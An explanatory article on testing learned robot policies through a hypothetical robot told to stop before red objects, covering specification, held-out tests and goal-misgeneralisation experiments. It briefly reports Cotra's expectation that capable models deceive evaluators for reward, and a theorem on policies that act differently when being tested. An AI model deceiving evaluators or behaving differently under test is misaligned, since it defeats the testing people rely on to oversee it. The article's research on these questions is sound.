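# Testing whether a learned robot does what it was told: diverse held-out test suites and the red-object example

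## A robot that must stop before red objects: the task, the rule and the tests

Many engineers now train robots instead of writing out what they should do in each situation. They collect examples of good behaviour, or write a score that rewards it, and let a computer adjust a program until the results fit. The trained program is the robot's policy, which turns what the robot senses into actions. Training saves a lot of programming, but engineers who have seen the robot behave well in the training cases still need to find out what it will do in others. They usually do this by running it on held-out tests, which are cases that weren't used to train the policy or to choose between versions of it.

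A very simple hypothetical robot illustrates most of the difficulties. It is knee-high, moves on wheels, carries parcels along corridors and has one forward-facing camera. Its makers want it to stop before red objects.

### How the robot learns to stop

The makers could teach by demonstration. Someone drives the robot by remote control and brakes whenever a red thing comes up, while a computer logs each camera image together with the driver's command. The textbook method from there is behaviour cloning, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, lay out in four steps: collect the demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (usually a neural network), choose a measure of error, and adjust the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the error is small. With mean squared error, one common choice, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

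L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(xᵢ) − uᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is an image, uᵢ the command the driver gave, π_θ(xᵢ) the command the policy would give, and N the number of logged pairs. Nothing in the formula refers to red. Whatever in the images helps to predict the braking will bring the error down, and as Gammelli and colleagues point out, demonstrations hold a lot of information that has nothing to do with the task. If the driver only ever met red boxes on a grey floor, the floor may serve as a proxy cue, a feature that went along with the intended one in training and that the policy may have learned instead.

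The other route is reinforcement learning. The makers write a reward function, the robot tries different actions, and training favours behaviour that collects more reward over time. This usually happens in a computer simulation. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) explains that this is because learning takes many cycles and feedback from a real robot can be incomplete or late. Here the makers can mention red explicitly, but they can get the reward wrong. For example, if they only subtract a point for every red object the robot drives into, a robot that never moves gets a perfect score.

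### Why nobody can read the rule off the weights

An inspector could search hand-written code for the line that compares a colour with a threshold, but a trained network has only a long chain of arithmetic from the image to the wheels. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that are built on a large pretrained model and turn images and a written instruction into movements. No single number inside these networks has a meaning that a person can name, because the network represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers. Each number therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and each quantity is spread over several numbers.

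Researchers can undo some of the mixing. Ahmed and colleagues train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They name a pattern after a plain fact, such as the gripper being about to close, if the pattern is active almost only when that fact holds. They keep the name only if it also fits recordings they did not use to choose it. When they held one named pattern at a high value in a policy called OpenVLA, the arm made the named motion in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%, for twelve of the fourteen motion concepts.

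That is a good partial reading of the network, but it is still some way from a readable rule. Earlier work by Swann and colleagues classed at most one pattern in ten as general and found that most of the others fired only on a narrow set of scenes or episodes. Ahmed and colleagues dispute that work's conclusion. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that a policy can succeed at a task without forming clean concepts that carry over to new settings. The naming method also needs held-out recordings to check its names, so it can hardly replace held-out tests.

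Even a well-confirmed "red" pattern would show only that the network registers red, not that the robot will stop. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) probed a policy's internal activity and found its grounding, the link between words and things in the scene, intact and more than 99% decodable. The fault was later, in the pathway that produces the actions.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, gives a similar example of the gap between recognising red and acting on it. In the *Appendices* to her essay on AI takeover, researchers first show that a model recognises red, say by having it predict the colour of stop signs and strawberries. They then reward it every time it approaches a red object. Cotra asks whether they could correctly predict that it will do some other particular thing, such as approach purple objects because the training method happens to favour purple. She expects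 very capable models to do whatever earns the most reward, including deceiving their evaluators if that earns more. Many successful predictions like this, in different domains, would move her away from that view, because they would show that people understand the particular ways in which training falls short. The makers of the stopping robot hope, more modestly, that it does exactly what they trained it to do, even in places where they never trained it.

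### Four words and the decisions behind them

The makers cannot inspect the rule, so they have to judge the robot's behaviour, which means first deciding what behaviour is right. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, the statement of what the system should do. As Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin, "you can only verify what you can specify" (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*).

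CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from Georgetown University, gives an example of a task that is fairly easy to specify: choosing the tiles in an online puzzle that contain a traffic light. Even then, it may be unclear whether the pole counts as part of the light. "Stop before red objects" looks about as easy to specify, but the rule is harder to apply when someone has to mark a test with it.

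The first difficulty is deciding what counts as red. In *Perception of color emotions for single colors in red-green defective observers*, 93% of people with normal colour vision called a saturated red "red", and 87% did so for a dark red. Only 57% called a muted red "red", while 35% called it "pink", and 87% called a light red "pink". People also disagree about the best example of a colour. According to *NICE*, a paper on modelling colour names, speakers of different languages sometimes pick more similar examples than speakers of the same language. A study of road-sign colours for FHWA, the US highway agency, identified the border between red and orange as needing special attention in any revision of the official colour limits.

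Regulators define colours by measurement. The vehicle-lamp standard in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, uses coordinates on a standard diagram from 1931. The federal rules for road signs, in CustomsMobile's copy, also limit how bright a red sign may look by day and set separate colour limits for night. The robot's makers could define red by measurement too, but they would still have to specify whether they mean the object's own colour or its colour in the camera image. The two can differ, since a white wall under a red exit lamp appears red to the camera and a red box at dusk appears nearly black.

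The word "object" is also ambiguous. A red traffic light, a poster of a fire engine, a reflection in a glass door and a man in a red shirt could each count as a red object. In the interview, Kohli gives the example of a car. If a car is described as something with four wheels that moves along, a child on a four-wheeled scooter also fits the description. People correct for such loose descriptions because they share the concept, but the robot's makers have no guarantee that its policy shares it.

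The specification must also define "stop before". At one metre per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and brakes that slow it by one metre per second each second, the robot travels 0.7 metres before it stands still. If a red ball rolls out half a metre ahead, no policy can stop in time, so the specification has to exclude such cases to avoid faulting the policy for the limits of the brakes. It must also say how long a stop lasts, because otherwise a robot that pauses for half a second and then drives into the ball could pass the test.

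Two competent engineers could settle these questions quite differently if one worked for a factory where red marks danger and the other for a hospital where a stalled robot would block the beds.

| Point to settle | Factory | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Which shades are red | Any that at least half of a panel of viewers call red | Surface colours inside fixed limits, measured under standard light |
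| What is an object | Anything that looks red, including lamps, pictures, reflections and clothing | Solid things only; a separate sensor deals with people |
| How near is "before" | At least 1 metre away, anywhere in view | At least 0.3 metres away, and only in the robot's path |
| How long to stop | Until a person releases the robot | Until the path is clear |
| What to do in doubt | Stop | Slow to a crawl and call an operator |

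The muted red that 57% of viewers call red counts as red in the factory but may well not in the hospital. The test results depend on all of these choices. If both engineers mark the same 100 recorded runs, in which the robot stops properly for red boxes and bags but rolls past people in red shirts, they can reach different failure rates without either making a mistake. The factory engineer counts the shirts as red objects and finds 10 failures in 50 runs with a red object, a rate of 20%. The hospital engineer leaves out the 10 runs with shirts and finds no failures in the other 40.

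US regulators have had to define tests for a similar real rule. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must brake by itself when it is about to hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. The standard avoids arguments about what a pedestrian is by specifying the designs of the dummy car and mannequins used as targets. For a stopped car ahead and a driver who does not brake, the tester picks any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, and the car passes if it makes no contact. Daylight is at least 2,000 lux on the test surface and darkness at most 0.2. These definitions make the rule easy to apply, but the tests leave out dusk, well-lit streets, rain and fog. The standard is due to apply to most new vehicles from September 2029, although Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that lawsuits and a government freeze have left carmakers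 unsure whether, when and in what form it will take effect.

### Misses and false stops

The braking standard also tests for needless braking, since otherwise a car that brakes at everything could pass. Testers drive the car at 80 km/h over a steel plate lying flat on the road and between two parked dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking.

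The robot needs the same pair of measures. A miss is a run in which it fails to stop before a red object. A false stop is a run in which it stops although there is no red object before it. Each has its own rate:

- miss rate = misses ÷ runs with a red object before the robot
- false-stop rate = false stops ÷ runs with none

A robot that never moves has a miss rate of zero and a false-stop rate of 100%, and one that never brakes has the reverse. A single overall pass rate can hide either fault. For example, if 90 of 100 test runs contain a red object, the robot that never moves passes 90 of them. Whoever writes the specification must also choose how to weigh the two errors, and the factory and the hospital would presumably weigh them differently.

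A trained robot can end up never moving. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* describes a policy that predicted actions on held-out data with low error. It had learned to continue whatever motion the robot's joints were already making, so it could not start moving when its makers deployed it. The held-out data were genuine, but the makers had only compared predicted commands with recorded ones. Testing the stopping robot therefore requires letting it drive down a corridor and observing where it stops.

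### What the tests have to answer

The training set is everything that shaped the policy, here the logged drives or the trial runs. The test suite is the collection of test cases, with the rule for judging each. A held-out test may still closely resemble the training set. If the makers trained the robot with three red boxes in one corridor and now place the same boxes at new angles in that corridor, the test is in-distribution, meaning it uses the same objects, places and conditions as the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives an example with forks. Known forks under held-out lighting and viewing angles are in-distribution, while a new fork of similar design, seen from familiar angles, is near the edge of the distribution. A red kettle in the old corridor would also be near the edge, and a red kettle in a sunlit yard would be much further from the training data.

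Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of testing or use. DeepMind (2017) gives the example of an agent that trains in sunshine and then encounters rain. A robot can also cause this shift itself. Gammelli and colleagues describe how small errors accumulate once a cloned policy is in control. The robot turns a little late, sees the corridor from an angle that never occurred when the human was driving, makes another error, and drifts into situations that the demonstrations hardly cover.

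No training set covers every red object the robot might meet. Kohli told Wiblin that training examples are a "partial specification" of what people want from the machine, because they give the right output for only some inputs. Checking the policy against the examples is easy, since a computer can run it on each one and compare the outputs. For Kohli, the hard part is verifying that the machine has learned what its makers meant and has not merely memorised the examples.

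A few tests can show whether a person has understood a rule, because the tester and the person think alike. A new porter who stops for a red box, a red bag and a red kettle has almost certainly understood the rule. Kohli warns that we can't assume the same of a neural network. He gives the example of an image classifier that scores very well but labels a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the picture. The robot's makers therefore have to work out which held-out cases, and how many, would justify the same conclusion about the robot.

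## Why a narrow test set misleads: the argument and experiments with simulated agents

Suppose the makers of the stopping robot train it using only large red balls. They always put the ball beside the fire door in one corridor, and they keep only the images from each drive in which the driver was braking. The trained policy correctly stops in every training case, but several different rules would produce the same results.

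### Six rules that fit the training

The robot may stop for anything red, which is what its makers want. It may instead stop only for red balls, for anything large, or whenever it reaches the fire door. It may also stop for any object with a high red value in the camera image. A camera stores each point of an image as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), yellow is (255, 255, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255), so a policy that uses only the red number can't tell them apart. The robot may also always stop, because the training data contain no case where it should have driven on.

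The table shows what the robot would do under each rule in eight test cases. The "anything red" column also gives the correct responses, and the last column lists the rules that a correct response excludes.

| Test case | Anything red | Red balls | Anything large | At the fire door | High red value | Always | Excluded by a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red ball, fire door | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | none |
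| Large red ball, lobby | stop | stop | stop | go | stop | stop | fire door |
| Small red ball, fire door | stop | stop | go | stop | stop | stop | large |
| Large red box, fire door | stop | go | stop | stop | stop | stop | red balls |
| Large green ball, fire door | go | go | stop | stop | go | stop | large, fire door, always |
| No object, fire door | go | go | go | stop | go | stop | fire door, always |
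| Small red kettle, lobby | stop | go | go | go | stop | stop | red balls, large, fire door |
| Small yellow box, lobby | go | go | go | go | stop | stop | high red value, always |

The first row repeats the training and excludes nothing, because all six rules predict the same stop. A thousand more runs like it would exclude nothing either. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why. After the tests, the odds between two of the rules are

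P(anything red | results) / P(red balls | results) = [P(anything red) / P(red balls)] × [P(results | anything red) / P(results | red balls)]

Both rules make a stop equally likely in every run, so even a thousand runs leave the odds between the rules unchanged. The makers learn that the robot works reliably beside the fire door, but not whether it would stop for a red kettle.

The other rows separate the rules because they change something that training held fixed. A red box tests whether shape matters, and a red ball in the lobby tests whether location matters. But no test with a red object can exclude "always" or "high red value", however varied the objects are, because under both rules the robot stops for every red object. To exclude those rules, the makers need tests in which the robot should not stop, such as the yellow box.

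Two well-chosen cases are enough to rule out every wrong rule in this table. If the robot stops for the small red kettle in the lobby and drives past the small yellow box there, "anything red" is the only listed rule that fits. If it drives into the kettle, it may be following any of three wrong rules, because the kettle differs from the training balls in shape, size and place. To find out which, the makers would need pairs of cases that differ in only one respect.

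### Rules that nobody listed

Two tests are enough here only because the table has six rules, and the makers can't list every rule that training might have produced. The robot might stop for red things unless the sun shines into its lens, or unless the floor is carpeted. For any finite test suite, someone can write a rule that gets every test right and everything else wrong. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels can take about 10^29,592 different forms, so a suite of a million images would leave almost all of them untried. Most rules that pass the tests and fail everywhere else are absurd, and nobody would expect training to produce them, so the argument matters only when a wrong rule both fits the tests and is easy to learn.

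Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the argument into a theorem. The paper is about language models, but nothing in the proof depends on language. It makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the system in only finitely many situations.
- The system's behaviour may depend on a signal that goes along with being tested, such as a feature that the test situations share.
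- At least two candidate policies behave identically in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of what the tester presents and how the policy responds, averaged over the possible signals. Two policies that respond identically in every tested situation therefore give each possible record the same probability, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart better than chance.

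The theorem's conclusion rests almost entirely on the third assumption, which supposes a pair of policies that the tests can't separate. Santos-Grueiro therefore presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility result. Whether it applies to a particular robot depends on whether such a pair is plausible, and the table lists several for the robot trained on red balls.

The paper gives an example similar to the thousand red balls. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid must reach a goal without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts the agent meets in use. Santos-Grueiro imagines one policy that avoids lava everywhere, a second that steers by the guardrails and fails without them, and a third that takes a risky shortcut wherever guardrails are sparse. All three would pass all 1,000 tests. The second policy is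 merely fragile, while the third pursues a different goal. The theorem covers both because they look alike during testing.

The paper also derives a bound that is more useful to someone designing tests:

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

I(Z; R) is how much information the robot's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use. V is the largest difference in any action's probability between testing and use. If the observations carry 0.02 units of information (in natural logarithms), V is at most 0.2, so a robot that stops in 90% of test runs will stop in at least 70% of runs in use. At 0.5 units or more, the bound is at least 1 and no longer limits the difference. If every test happens in one corridor and no real job does, the observations carry about 0.69 units, enough to distinguish testing from use every time. This is a good reason to test the robot in places like those where it will work.

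### When a few tests would be enough

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) reported a much more encouraging result in *Value Alignment Verification*. They proved that, under strong assumptions, there is a short set of questions, like a driving test, that shows whether any robot shares its tester's aims.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks actions that maximise its total expected reward under some reward function. The second is that the robot and the human score situations by the same list of features. The human's reward for a situation s is R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w gives the weight of each one. The robot's reward is w′ · φ(s), where w′ gives its own weights. The tester has to find out whether w′ leads to the right actions.

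To do this, the tester takes each situation s and compares a best action a with a worse action b. Let Φ(s, a) be the features that the robot can expect to accumulate if it takes a and then behaves well. The robot's weights must favour a, which means

w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

Each comparison gives one such inequality. Many of these follow from others, so the tester can drop them. If w′ satisfies the rest, the robot will choose correctly in every situation in that environment, including those the tester never tried.

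In one example, the robot moves around an island where it gains 50 points on a green square, loses 1 on a white square and loses 50 on a blue square, which is water. Two questions are enough to test whether it behaves as intended. The first is whether it would rather go to the green square than cross more white ones, and the second is whether it would rather cross white squares than blue. In a driving simulation with artificial preferences, one test with six questions was perfectly accurate. A small pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

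Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built test environments are enough to check a rational robot across infinitely many environments that share the same situations and reward, even if the available actions and their effects differ. But the tester must see the robot's entire policy in each test environment.

A real camera-driven robot doesn't meet these assumptions. A cloned policy copies a driver's commands, and nothing in its training makes its behaviour maximise one reward in every situation. Its makers may think in terms of red surfaces while the network responds to the red values of the image's pixels, so the two may not share features. The policy also has no reward function or preferences that the makers can query, so they can only watch what it does. Brown and colleagues say that exact verification is impossible from behaviour alone, because the robot might act differently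 the next time it is in the same situation. They instead use rules of thumb to choose the test situations, and the resulting tests sometimes pass a robot that should fail. The result about two environments doesn't solve the problem either, because seeing the entire policy of a camera-driven robot would mean seeing its response to every possible image. A new kind of red object would also add situations that the theorem doesn't cover.

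The two papers' results are compatible because Santos-Grueiro lets the policy be almost anything, while Brown and colleagues restrict it until a few answers determine all the rest. The number of tests the makers need therefore depends on how many wrong rules they can exclude beforehand. Experiments with simulated agents suggest that the makers should be cautious about excluding simple wrong rules.

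### Agents that learned a proxy cue

A policy that has learned a proxy cue can show what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which it stays competent under new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A robot told to stop for red objects has lost its competence if it jams itself against a wall in an unfamiliar yard. If it steers well around the yard but stops before every large green bin and runs over a red toy, it is still competent but is following the wrong rule.

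Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They argue that it requires training varied enough to teach a robust skill, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback.

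The best-known demonstration by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts on the left and collects a single coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates any number of levels with different obstacles, but the coin is always at the far right. Langosco's team trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but they often went straight past the coin.

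In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, just by bumping into it. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Like the thousand red balls, the 100,000 levels varied a great deal, but not in the one respect that would have separated "get the coin" from "go right".

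"Go right" was only one possible explanation, since the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and did not change significantly when a coin was visible. One training run had produced two different proxies in the same agent, so someone who inspected only the critic would have been wrong about where the agent would go.

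When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went past the coin far less often. But small variations don't always work. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner. The agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, the agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

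An agent can learn a proxy that doesn't match the goal perfectly in training. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues gave them twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

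### Colour, shape and luck

Another maze experiment is closer to the red-object problem. In training, the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so the agent could not find it by learning a location. The test maze contained a yellow gem, which matched the old goal's colour, and a red line, which matched its shape. In the 102 runs where the red line did not block the way, the agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time.

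Such agents do not necessarily favour colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. They found that the original game shrank the picture before passing it to the agent, which hid the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. When they redrew both objects in pure colours and simplified the maze, most agents still went to the yellow gem.

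Then they replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents went to the green line instead. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green values in the image. An agent that uses the green values can be drawn to a green line, and a human observer will think it is choosing by shape. On plain black backgrounds, agents trained on the yellow line split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice in that test accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour channel explains much of the behaviour, but not all. The "high red value" rule in the table also relies on a single colour channel.

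Chance largely determined which channel an agent followed. The agents in each comparison differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of training levels, yet some went for the line and others for the gem. Most remained competent, with a typical trained agent reaching an object in about 4 steps, against 96 for random movement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while still finding its way efficiently.

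If the makers of the stopping robot test it thoroughly and then retrain it with the same data and code, the new policy may follow a different rule, so they have to test it again.

### The agent that followed the wrong guide

Researchers set up most of these failures on purpose, but in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe one that they found in an existing agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional landscape in the right order, which changed between episodes. In training it sometimes had a partner, a bot scripted to visit the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot left.

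In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent navigated the obstacles skilfully but followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was also a failure, but a less harmful one, because an agent that does nothing loses few points.

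In another of their examples, the unvaried factor was episode length. An agent on a grid collected apples and avoided monsters, and it could pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. It trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step test episodes, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes didn't do this. A stopping robot trained and tested only on two-minute drives could have a similar problem on an eight-hour shift, and testing it with more varied red objects wouldn't reveal the problem.

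### An arm trained to reach a red sphere

An older experiment is the closest to the red-object robot. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated Fetch and Jaco robot arms to reach a red sphere that they saw through a camera. Some arms also received joint readings. Some trained with domain randomisation, which here meant that the colours and textures of everything except the target changed continually.

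Every arm trained with the red sphere as the only object to reach for. In the tests, Dai and colleagues added a yellow sphere, a blue sphere or a red cube beside it. The red sphere was always present, so an arm could succeed by ignoring the added object. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arm reached its target, averaged over separately trained arms and over 80 target positions for the Fetch or 250 for the Jaco.

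| Arm | Randomised training | Joint readings | Red sphere alone | With yellow sphere | With blue sphere | With red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | no | no | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| Fetch | no | yes | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 24.3 |
| Fetch | yes | no | 98.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 91.3 |
| Fetch | yes | yes | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 96.3 |
| Jaco | no | no | 99.5 | 28.1 | 72.0 | 27.4 |
| Jaco | no | yes | 99.5 | 45.1 | 91.4 | 25.8 |
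| Jaco | yes | no | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 63.6 |
| Jaco | yes | yes | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 97.0 |

Nearly every arm would have scored close to full marks in a test with the red sphere alone. Adding other objects showed how much the arms differed. Without randomised training, the Jaco arms did badly beside the yellow sphere and the red cube, which both have a high red value, and much less badly beside the blue sphere, which has none. Dai and colleagues conclude that these arms mainly detected large areas of red. The blue sphere still reduced their performance somewhat, perhaps because their training had never included a second object. The Fetch arms mostly coped with the yellow sphere, but the one with joint readings failed in three trials out of four beside the red cube, so it seems to have relied on the target's colour and made little use of its shape.

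Randomised training nearly removed the problem, and it also helped somewhat with changes that the training had not included. Those arms had not seen a second object in training either, and a reflective table, also new, hardly affected the randomised Fetch arms. But when Dai and colleagues moved the camera 20 centimetres to the side, the same Fetch arms succeeded in only 9% to 15% of trials. In dim light, the success rate of the randomised Jaco arm with joint readings fell from 99% to 44%. A tester who had tried only new colours and extra objects would have judged these arms robust.

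Even the good scores in the table may depend on where the extra object was. In a separate check, Dai and colleagues took the best arm of each type and moved the yellow sphere or the red cube between nine positions. They concluded that position hardly matters, because the scores varied little between positions. But with the red cube, all four types of randomised arm did much worse than in the main test. The Jaco arm with joint readings, for example, reached its target in 46% of trials, against 97% in the table. The check should have produced higher scores, because it used only the best arm of each type, while the main figure is an average over several trained arms. Perhaps the cube's original position was easy for these arms.

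### Would broad pretraining help?

A reasonable objection is that these agents were small, learned from scratch, and were trained in settings that tied the intended cue to a proxy almost perfectly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence about how often such failures happen in practice. Many current robot policies start from a large model already trained on a huge number of pictures and sentences. That data includes kettles, cars and coats that people describe as red, so "red" may be a more natural rule for the model to learn than "large" or "beside the fire door". Shah and colleagues list pretraining among the things that often make systems more robust.

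The newest maze study, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bears on part of this objection. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence, which makes the first stage a small-scale form of pretraining. Brown and Young then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

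Shape usually influenced the agents' choice more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found in their maze. Brown and Young link this to a known bias in the kind of image network they used. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents' attraction to it grew stronger, and they learned less about the second goal's new features.

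This partly supports the objection about the stopping robot. If earlier training has already made redness important, later training on red balls should strengthen redness and leave "ball" comparatively weak. The same mechanism would work against the makers if earlier training had made roundness important instead. The agents' choices were also fairly predictable. Brown and Young forecast them from the training history, using a model with 57 fitted numbers shared by all the agents. It did better than the alternatives they tried, even for agents with two stages of training when they had fitted it only to agents with one. Testers could eventually use such forecasts to decide which wrong rules to look for first. But these were networks of 4.8 million weights with one random seed for each training history, so the study can't show what broad pretraining does.

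Older work on image and language models suggests that pretraining helps most when the later training data contain some exceptions to the proxy. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) discusses an earlier finding that pretrained language models perform better when a misleading pattern no longer holds, because they generalise better from the few counterexamples in their training data. The paper's own hypothesis is that pretraining improves extrapolation somewhat but can't correct a bias in the task's training data. If so, a pretrained robot could learn a lot from a handful of red kettles among the red balls, but might still learn the wrong rule if there were no kettles.

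Pretraining can also introduce its own proxies. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that image models carry misleading associations from pretraining into their new task, especially when there are few new training examples. Adjusting the new data reduced this bias. In one test on photographs of faces, changing the strength of a misleading association in those data from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half without lowering performance.

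A direct test of the objection would train a broadly pretrained robot policy on a single confounded cue and then separate the cues, and none of these studies does that. Some evidence suggests, though, that large pretrained policies also take shortcuts. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that one such policy, told not to do a task, did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy given no instructions succeeded in 86% to 99.6% of trials on three sets of simulated tasks, close to the full policy's 92% to 98.8%, because each scene was paired with only one task. On a fourth set, where the same scene could be paired with several tasks, it succeeded in 9.8% of trials, compared with 97.4% for the full policy. A high score on the first three sets is therefore not evidence that a policy uses its instructions.

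## Choosing the test cases: what to vary, what to combine and what to contrast

In most of the failures described so far, an agent relied on something that stayed the same throughout training, such as the coin's position, the partner's route or the length of an episode. The makers of the stopping robot can therefore start by listing what stayed the same in their own training but might change in use. Testers call each thing they vary on purpose a factor, and the values it can take its levels.

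### Listing the factors

The specification is a good place to start, because the words that were hard to define ("red", "object", "stop before") suggest things to vary, such as shade, kind of object and speed. In the logged drives, every ball was large, lay still and sat beside the same fire door, so size, motion and location are worth varying too. Walking through the building with the robot's camera at several times of day adds the lighting, the backgrounds and the trolleys that hide half of an object. Past failures of this robot and similar ones also suggest test cases. For example, one of the simulated arms trained to reach a red sphere succeeded less than half as often in dim light, which is a reason to test at dusk.

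| Factor | Levels | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object (8) | ball, box, bag, kettle, bucket, cushion, toy lorry, wall-mounted hose reel | Training used only balls |
| Shade (5) | bright, dark, crimson, orange-red, muted | People disagree about which shades are red |
| Size (4) | 10, 20, 40, 80 cm | Training used only large balls |
| Approach speed (4) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 m/s | Braking distance grows with speed |
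| Lighting (5) | daylight, ceiling lamps, dusk, low sun in the lens, red exit lamp | The robot will work day and night |
| Background (5) | fire door, carpeted office, brick wall, glass door, lobby | Training used one corridor |
| Occlusion (4) | 0, 25, 50, 75% of the object hidden | Trolleys and beds will get in the way |
| Motion (3) | still, crossing, rolling towards the robot | The training balls never moved |

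Even this list leaves out camera position and episode length, which both mattered in earlier experiments. Moving the camera by 20 centimetres made otherwise robust arms fail most attempts, and the agent that hoarded shields went wrong only in long episodes. Designers vary only what they think of, which is probably the most serious objection to the whole approach. Hollander (2025), who works on testing driverless cars at the company Foretellix, uses the term "spec bug" for "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". He connects spec bugs with unknown unknowns and thinks they may be the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy.

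One response is for the testers to set the eight factors in the table and randomize everything else, such as the camera's tilt, the floor's polish, the number of people nearby and the time since the robot was last switched on. Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016) describes randomness as the easiest way to add variety to test runs. It is less likely to expose a failure whose cause is rare. If the robot fails on wet floors and a tenth of the runs have one, the chance that 40 runs include no wet floor is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If only one run in a thousand has a wet floor, the chance is 96%. The testers also have to log the random conditions, or they won't notice that the failures all happened on wet floors. Randomization is also limited to conditions that the test hall or simulator can produce, so a simulator without puddles will never reveal the problem.

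Another reply is to ask people who didn't build the robot to write some of the tests. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier*, also from Hollander, lists looking for missing situations and keeping verification independent among the requirements for testing an AI system. A hospital porter might think of red waste bins or Christmas decorations, which an engineer could easily forget. Outside authors who work from the makers' specification may still miss what it leaves out, so it is probably better to show them the building first.

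### From 192,000 cases to 40

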